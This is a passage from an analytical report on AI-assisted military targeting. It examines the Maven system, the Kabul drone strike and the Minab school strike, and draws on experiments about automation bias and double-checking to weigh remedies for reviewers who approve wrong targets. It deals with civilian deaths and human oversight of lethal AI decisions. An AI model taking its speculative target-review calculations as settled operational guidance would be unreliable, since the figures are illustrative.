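The corps measured these speeds in exercises, and they do not show how often the small team would have struck the wrong target. A faster process can still make fewer errors of some kinds. The CSET study describes the old process as manual and prone to error at every stage, from collecting data to matching weapons with targets. A digital transfer removes the chance that a tired officer mistypes a coordinate, and the corps can now complete one in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET.

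The largest test came in the war with Iran. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. That is about one target every 86 seconds.

### The Kabul strike of 2021

American teams had approved wrong targets before Maven became central to their work. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. No published account of the inquiry mentions software nominating the target. Officials had intelligence that somebody would use a Toyota Corolla in an attack. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* recounts that a strike cell in Qatar picked out the car of Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, and followed it around the city. CBS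 News reported that the tracking lasted eight hours.

Central Command, which ran the operation, investigated first. The defence secretary then assigned a second review to someone outside the chain of command, the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said. He had 29 people interviewed. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his conclusion that execution errors had combined with "confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He found no crime and no criminal negligence by any individual. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he calls the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people.

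Watching for longer can make this bias worse. Suppose the team first thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the driver was an attacker. Over the day it saw ten ordinary acts, such as loading the car or stopping at an office, that an aid worker and an attacker would be equally likely to do. The estimate should have stayed at 10 per cent. If the team treated each act as one and a half times as likely if the driver was an attacker, its estimate would have reached about 87 per cent by evening. Everyone watching the same video with the same briefing would have grown more confident together.

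Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said also found evidence of a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. He acknowledged that he had weeks to study data that the team had to absorb in hours. He also knew that children had died, so he knew what to look for.

His report recommended a "red team" to play devil's advocate about what the others thought they were seeing. This suits the failure better than another approver would, because the Kabul strike already had more than one approver, but nobody had the job of asking what an innocent driver's day would look like. However, the red team's members would probably watch the same video, and colleagues may discount an objection from someone whose job is to object.

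The Kabul strike is a useful baseline for judging Maven because many people agreed on a wrong target that no machine had proposed. When an approval chain that includes Maven makes a similar error, the software did not necessarily cause it.

### Civilian-harm staff, added and removed

The Pentagon responded to the Kabul strike by adding staff focused mainly on civilians. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes a strategy launched in 2022 that called for mapping civilians' locations in real time and analysing the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed since then. Their opinion is informed, but people who built or valued a programme are not neutral judges of it.

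Turse's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the cuts to civilian protection staff removed about 90 per cent of posts across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people, and reduced Central Command's own team from ten people to one.

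### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and an American database still listed the site as a Guard facility. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times, a wall separating the school from the compound went up some time between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website.

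An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command later built the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, sources told CNN (reproduced in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). One reason nobody corrected the entry sooner, according to The New York Times (2026), is that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which concentrated on missiles and other countries.

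The target then went through the usual reviews. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage. This was a common-mode failure. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared old satellite pictures with new ones. It is unclear whether anybody asked for that comparison.

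NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown its walls and play area, which commercial satellites had already photographed by then. Either the officials' images were older or less clear than reported, or nobody checked them for signs of a school.

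CNN has also reported that software used to develop targets carried repeated alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In the version carried by KEYT, a Californian television station, two sources say senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency". If the sources are right, this was not automation bias, because people overrode a correct warning from the software.

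The Bloomberg account contains something like automation bias at another point in the chain. Officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is not clear why. Staff who expected a warning and saw none would have had a reason not to look further, as in an omission error. Both accounts can be true if the commanders dismissed the alerts in one place and later reviewers worked in another where none appeared, but this is a guess because neither report describes what each reviewer had on screen.

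Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If one commander had reviewed 1,000 of them over three 12-hour days, he would have had about two minutes for each. Commanders can share or delegate approvals, so the actual time per target may have been longer.

No member of the civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Such a review was not compulsory but had become routine, and officials blamed the lack of one on both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. A review might not have caught the error, but the team maps where civilians live and gather, so its members were more likely than most to consult a source other than the military database. Even ten reviewers would have needed 100 hours each to spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets, so they would have had to choose which sites to examine. They may or may not have chosen this one, which was less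 than 100 yards from other buildings on a naval base.

### What the evidence shows about the AI

Headlines have called Minab both an AI failure and a human one. The claims underneath have very different support.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The site was already mislabelled when it entered Maven | Bloomberg's and CNN's sources agree | Well supported |
| Staff used Maven to prepare the list that included the site | Officials in the inquiry, speaking anonymously | Fairly well supported |
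| Maven itself recommended the school for the first day | The same officials say it "emerged" as a recommended target | Likely, but the wording could also describe a choice by staff |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | The same officials' judgement | Plausible, with the underlying evidence unpublished |
| The school would have escaped without Maven | No direct evidence | Inference |

The last claim could be wrong because the false record existed before Maven and would have misled people planning by hand. But preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and people in the inquiry said Maven condensed much of that work into minutes. Without Maven, staff might have had to settle for a shorter list, with more hours for each target.

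Sources also disagree about what Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, does within Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. None of them establishes what, if anything, Claude produced about the school.

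The system's drafting of legal justifications deserves more attention than it has had. A lawyer who starts from its draft is like a second nurse who is asked "can you check this morphine?" and so hears the expected answer before checking. The lawyer may still find a fault, but first sees the case as presented by the software whose output they are reviewing.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not published the report of its inquiry, which might settle these questions. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defence secretary intended to withhold it until after the midterms. The Pentagon says that the investigation is still under way, but officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete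 for months. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider both this strike and another American attack on the same day war crimes.

### The rules on human judgement

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's main policy on the subject, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a presidential memo of 5 June ordered an updated directive. No updated directive appears to have come out since.

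The directive offers little protection against an error like Minab's. It covers weapons that, once activated, choose and attack targets without further human action. Maven proposes targets for an officer to approve, so this approval process falls largely outside the directive. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum time and does not require the approver to see particular evidence. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

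The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that a person currently initiates each action, and it envisions future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. Operators in the Berlin control room worked under the second arrangement, and nobody stopped the errors they missed. The doctrine also advises against over-reliance on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Пентагон может передать ИИ функцию выбора целей в бою*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

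### The case for layers with different jobs

The military has a good argument that its approval chain is better than the pairs in the laboratory experiments. Skitka's students and the Berlin operators checked for the same thing as their partners. In an American strike, the analyst, the lawyer and the weapons specialist look for different mistakes, so none of them can assume that a colleague has covered their part. This should reduce social loafing.

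Reviewers may also catch more errors if they specialise. Suppose four reviewers have an hour each and there are four kinds of error. If each reviewer spreads the hour over all four kinds and catches 30 per cent of the errors, independently of the others, the group misses 24 per cent. If each spends the hour on a different kind and catches 90 per cent of it, the group misses 10 per cent.

Overlap between different jobs can also help catch errors. American forces were also striking the base next to the school, and anyone estimating collateral damage from those strikes should have checked what the neighbouring buildings were. A current image would have shown a playground. A shared system such as Maven could show such a finding to everyone at once. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 would have benefited from shared information of this kind.

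The weakness of specialisation is that it leaves very few people to catch each kind of error. If the identity specialist has a false record, the lawyer's hour on proportionality will not correct it. In the example, if identity errors are a quarter of the total and the identity specialist catches none of them, the share of errors missed rises from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent. Any errors in a shared picture also reach everyone who uses it.

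Outsiders cannot tell how well the layers of review work in practice, because the military has not published how many nominations each step rejects. The two first-day attacks that the United Nations investigators singled out are a tiny share of more than 1,000 targets. That is only weak evidence that the reviews usually work, because reporters would not cover a strike on an empty building that the database had mislabelled.

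Since Minab, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. It could have spotted the school if it compared the database with recent images or the school's website. If it reads only the database, it will repeat the database's errors, and staff who wrongly expected Maven to catch outdated records now have more reason to leave that check to it.

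## What the cases imply for sign-off on machine-nominated targets

An approval chain can pass a wrong target because its members check too little or because the information they check is wrong. In the laboratory experiments, participants could find the evidence against the machine by checking the information they had. In the military cases, that evidence was often in other sources, such as a recent photograph of a school that the database still listed as a naval facility. The table compares the main tests of a second checker with the three military cases.

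| Case | Order of checks | Could people see each other's verdicts? | Evidence | Individual feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a flight simulation, 2000 | Parallel | Yes, they could talk | Same gauges | None reported | No measurable gain from a partner |
| Airline crews, 2001 | Parallel | Yes | Same instruments | None reported | Crews still made both types of error, with no solo pilots for comparison |
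| Berlin control room, 2016 | Parallel | No | Same readings | None | Pairs checked 87% of outputs and solo operators 78%, which could be chance |
| Berlin control room, 2018 | Parallel | No | Same readings | Some teams expected it | Only those teams beat solo operators |
| Quality control, 2022 | Sequential | In one of two experiments | Same products | None reported | Pairs found more defects in both |
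| Simulated nursing sessions, 2026 | Sequential | No | Same prescriptions | None reported | Pairs found 78% of errors and single nurses 66% |
| Groups advised by COMPAS, 2023 | Discussion | Yes | Same facts and prediction | None during the task | Groups followed more wrong predictions than individuals |
| Patriot crews and the F/A-18, 2003 | Reports between sites | Yes | Same software, probably the same interference | None in time | They killed a friendly pilot |
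| Lavender, 2023 | Sequential | Yes, only approved names moved on | Mostly the software's rating | Little, according to officers | Officers describe near-automatic approval, which the army denies |
| Minab, 2026 | Sequential | Yes, only approved targets moved on | Same outdated record | Not known | Reviewers approved a school |

In every case, the people involved relied largely on the same evidence. None of these experiments tested giving the second checker a different source, the change that would probably have mattered most in Minab.

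### Why some pairs gained and others did not

The results conflict most sharply between the Berlin control room and Cymek and Manzey's quality-control experiments. Partners in the control room, who checked at the same time, gained little or nothing, while pairs in the experiments, who checked in turn, did better than solo inspectors even when the second person put in less effort.

Cymek later tested the sequential arrangement on a different task in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched 320 blurred, mammogram-like images for the letter E among similar-looking Fs, and one image in ten contained an E. In the first experiment, where the check was blinded, people working alone found 40 per cent of the Es, while the first and second inspectors together found 71 per cent. Two independent people as good as the solo inspectors would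 have found about 64 per cent, so there was no sign of loafing.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed a partner had made. The marks were correct in three blocks of images and missed every E in the fourth. In that last block, the pairs still found 67 per cent of the Es.

The order of work may partly explain the different results. In the control room both partners looked at the same output in the same few seconds, and each could leave the checking to the other. In the image search each person went through all the images in turn, so a pair spent about 15 seconds on each image and a solo inspector about 8. The solo inspectors also missed most of the Es, which left a lot for a partner to find. Cymek concludes that double checks are most useful where one person falls far short of the level needed, and where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

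That doesn't explain why the student pilots, who also missed many errors, did not do measurably better with a partner. One possible reason is that the pilot could press the button before the co-pilot objected.

The pairs in the image search also had an advantage over real ones, because neither person could defer to the other or overrule them. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined the scores of people who had never worked together. The experiments show that people can keep up their effort when they believe somebody else is checking too, but not how they behave when a colleague has the final say.

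The second experiment showed one sign of deference. Inspectors who saw their partner's marks raised an average of 0.42 false alarms, compared with 1.58 for people working alone. Despite this caution, they found almost as many of the unmarked Es as solo inspectors did. But marking an image resembles objecting to a target, so people who follow a colleague they think reliable may object less often.

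Other studies suggest that the colleague's record matters. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people who checked a document after somebody else spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker had been very reliable, but not if that checker had been less reliable. In a later simulation of checking copper parts for cracks, people who heard that their partner was highly experienced found as many flaws as those who heard nothing, apparently because they could see that the partner was missing a third of the flaws. A commander who never learns of an analyst's mistakes is more like the people who followed a very reliable checker.

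### An invented approval chain

An example with invented numbers shows how much these failures could matter. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and three people review them in turn. A strike goes ahead only if all three approve. The table shows how many wrong targets remain after each review.

| Assumption | After one review | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
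| Each reviewer independently catches half of the errors | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| The second catches only 25% of those left, and the third 10% | 50 | 37.5 | 33.8 |
| Nobody can see 60 of the errors in the shared file, and each reviewer independently catches half of the rest | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| 60 errors are invisible, and the later reviewers catch only 25% and 10% of the visible ones | 80 | 75 | 73.5 |

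If the later reviewers slacken, they together stop about 16 errors instead of about 38. If 60 errors cannot be detected from the file, even three diligent reviewers let through 65 in total.

Checking a separate source can catch more errors than adding a third reader of the same file. In the third row, one person reading the file leaves 80 errors. If a second reviewer consults separate information and catches half of them, whether or not they are visible in the file, 40 remain. That reviewer would need to catch only about 19 per cent of the 80 to match three people reading the same file.

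This advantage depends on how many errors cannot be detected from the file alone. With these catch rates, one reader plus a separate source catches more errors than three readers if more than 20 of the 100 errors are of this kind, and fewer if less than 20 are. No army has published the real proportion. An army could estimate it by investigating a random sample of nominations with fresh intelligence and counting how many of the mistakes a careful reader of the original file could have found.

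Extra reviewers also reject valid targets. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the valid targets that reach them, one reviewer rejects 45 of the 900 and three together reject 128. In the first row of the table, the two added reviewers prevent about 38 wrong approvals but reject 83 more valid targets. In the third row, they prevent 15 wrong approvals and reject the same number of valid targets.

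### Remedies for people who check too little

Blinding seems to have prevented loafing in the 2022 experiments, but it barely changed how much the pairs found in the image search.

Hiding earlier decisions from later reviewers in an approval chain is also hard. A target reaches the second reviewer because the first approved it, so removing the first reviewer's name and comments hides very little. To hide the first decision, the chain would have to send the second reviewer rejected nominations too. If all three reviewers in the invented example reviewed every nomination, they would do 3,000 reviews instead of about 2,740.

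*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research suggesting that hiding the machine's verdict until a person has decided might also help. But if analysts receive only files that software has nominated, receiving a file reveals the verdict. To hide it, an army could mix in files that the software had not nominated and ask the analyst to judge each one before revealing which were nominated. Reviewing the extra files would take time, and the analyst might approve one of them by mistake.

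Individual feedback worked well in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, where people who expected it checked about as often as solo operators. In the invented chain, feedback that fully restored the later reviewers' effort would reduce wrong approvals from about 34 to 12 or 13. With 60 hidden errors, the same feedback would reduce wrong approvals only from 73.5 to 65.

Feedback also requires finding out which approvals were wrong, and Lavender's users say that they rarely learned this. Supervisors could plant nominations they know to be wrong, such as a file that lists a building as a barracks when its latest photographs show a clinic, and count how often reviewers reject them. Airport systems similarly insert pictures of weapons among the bags. If a reviewer rejects 25 of 50 planted files, the true rate of catching such errors probably lies between 36 and 64 per cent. That range is narrow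 enough to identify somebody who approves nearly everything, but not to rank two fairly careful reviewers.

Planting errors also makes them less rare. Cymek notes that searchers who practise on images with many targets may do better when targets become rare again. Planting should help most with records that are nearly always right, such as entries in an established database, and less with a list on which one name in ten is wrong.

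No published trial has tested reviewers with planted false nominations in military targeting. A high detection rate would prove little if the planted mistakes were easier to spot than real ones, so some should be detectable only by checking a source outside the database. A planted target that passed every review would be dangerous unless a separate control stopped the strike.

The evidence for bias training is direct but narrow, since it comes from crews tested minutes after the training. If training cut a lone reviewer's mistakes in the invented chain by about a third, as it did for Skitka's crews, about 34 wrong targets would remain instead of 50. That is as many as would remain with three reviewers if the second and third barely checked.

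The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. This is sensible but may not be enough, since Skitka's students underrated their aid and relied on it anyway.

### Remedies for poor information

A separate source is the only remedy considered here that reduces the number of hidden errors. The evidence for it comes from arithmetic and from accidents such as those involving the F/A-18 and Minab, not from trials.

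The work needed to consult a second source depends on the target. Looking at a recent commercial satellite image of a building may take minutes, whereas finding an informant who knows a particular man may take weeks or be impossible. Someone must also make sure that the software has not already used the second source.

The way evidence is presented can help or hinder a reviewer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase people's reliance on an AI's answer, though they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A paragraph explaining why a building is a barracks may therefore make a reviewer more confident without helping him check. Showing the newest photograph and its date beside the database entry would make checking easy, and the reviewer would also see if there was no recent photograph.

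### Time and the freedom to refuse

Nobody can read the intelligence on a person and check it for contradictions in 20 seconds, but requiring a longer review does not guarantee better checking. The students who followed the robot took as long as those who worked alone and still probably missed more, and the team in Kabul watched the wrong car for eight hours.

Requiring a specific action is probably better than requiring a minimum review time. The reviewer could enter on a form the date of the latest image, or one fact that would be different if the target were civilian. The reviewer may still do this carelessly, but a supervisor can at least check the answer against the file.

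If each review had to last at least half an hour, reviewing 1,000 nominations three times each would take at least 1,500 hours, or 125 people working a 12-hour day. Reviewing each nomination once would take at least 500 hours. Whether an army should use the longer process depends on how many errors the extra reviewers can detect.

Protected refusal means a reviewer can stop a strike without extra work or damage to his career. Beck and colleagues' experiment supports making rejection as easy as approval, for instance with a form that asks for equally detailed reasons either way. None of the experiments tested protection from an angry superior, which may matter more in an army. A formal rule protecting refusal may not change what officers expect to happen to them if they refuse.

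The drawback is again that people reject valid targets. In the calculation based on Chiang's experiment, giving each member of a pair a veto blocked most of COMPAS's correct predictions as well as most of its wrong ones. An army could therefore require more agreement to strike a suspect when the decision can wait than to intercept an incoming missile.

### A European law that requires two people

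The European Union's AI Act already requires two people to check the results of remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a street with a database to identify people. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

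The recital explaining this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows that lawmakers were concerned about the serious consequences of a wrong match. They accepted that both people might come from the same organisation and that one might be the person operating the system.

Article 14(5) does not define "separately". It could mean that each person must judge the match without seeing the other's answer, or only that each must confirm it. A second officer could catch a careless mistake by the first, but both could be misled by the same blurred video still or old photograph, because the article does not require them to use different evidence.

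The requirement for two people also has large exceptions. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. During the negotiations, Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reported that a draft had widened the exemption. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this software, so the exceptions could remove the second checker from many of the decisions that matter most to the person identified.

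Article 2(3) excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes from the law, so Article 14(5) would not apply to a face match that an army used only to choose a target. The requirement has not yet taken effect for civilian users either. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

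Article 14 also requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise this as too narrow, because the bias also depends on how the organisation using the software arranges the work. They suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. That research offers only limited evidence that awareness training works.

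### The nuclear two-person rule

Supporters of two-person approval may point to the rule for handling American nuclear weapons, which requires at least two authorised people to be present wherever somebody could gain access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step. In Minuteman launch control centres, two officers must turn launch keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both.

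The rule mainly guards against one person's unauthorised act. A disturbed or malicious officer cannot launch alone, and a colleague can see what he is doing. This works even if the two officers have the same training and read the same order, provided that they don't both want to break the rules. The rule doesn't protect against a shared mistake. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning, and the order carried valid codes, both officers could follow their procedures correctly and turn their keys.

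A similar rule would still be useful for machine-nominated targets. It could prevent misconduct, such as an officer adding people to a tracking system on his own, as one of Abraham's sources said he had done. But an army could follow the rule and still have almost no protection in a case like the school in Minab, where both people would probably have read the same database entry.

### Carrying the results over to combat

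Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers working for an hour or two, with nobody's life at stake. Professional training and higher stakes might make officers more careful, while fatigue, fear and months of routine approvals might make them less careful. Linda Onnasch, who worked on the experiment with the robot, expects a greater loss of motivation in long shifts with little feedback, according to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, but her experiment did not test such shifts.

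The experiments also left out much of what makes targeting difficult. Pairs were usually strangers of equal rank, whereas an analyst may have to contradict a commander, and no enemy was trying to deceive them. Cymek reports that several participants found each E in the image search, so every error was detectable in principle. The error in a file on a man who has borrowed a phone may not be. The percentages from the experiments are therefore poor predictions of how many wrong targets an army would approve, though the reasons for failure, such as a shared source or an unseen verdict, are likely to carry over.

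Some critics doubt that any arrangement of reviewers can work. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an accuracy-trust paradox, in which people trust a more accurate system more and so detect fewer of its failures, and finds no clear remedy in the research. The European Parliament took a milder view and warned, in an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, that having a person correct the machine is not feasible in all cases.

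Despite the paradox, a more accurate machine can lead to fewer wrong strikes per nomination. Suppose one machine is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets and reviewers catch half of the errors, so 50 pass. A better machine is wrong about 10, and its reviewers, who trust it more, catch only one, so 9 pass. The danger is that the army then uses the better machine far more. At 10,000 nominations, 90 errors would pass, more than the 50 from the first machine, even though the better machine errs a tenth as often.

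The critics' case is strongest when an army most wants speed. Giving 1,000 targets three half-hour reviews each in a day would take 125 reviewers. That is far more than the 20 or so people in the Maven exercises but a small fraction of the 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000, so software could save a great deal of labour even with slow reviews. But if all the reviewers read the same file, no reviewer would catch its hidden errors. An army that could not find a separate source in time would have to strike fewer targets or accept those errors.
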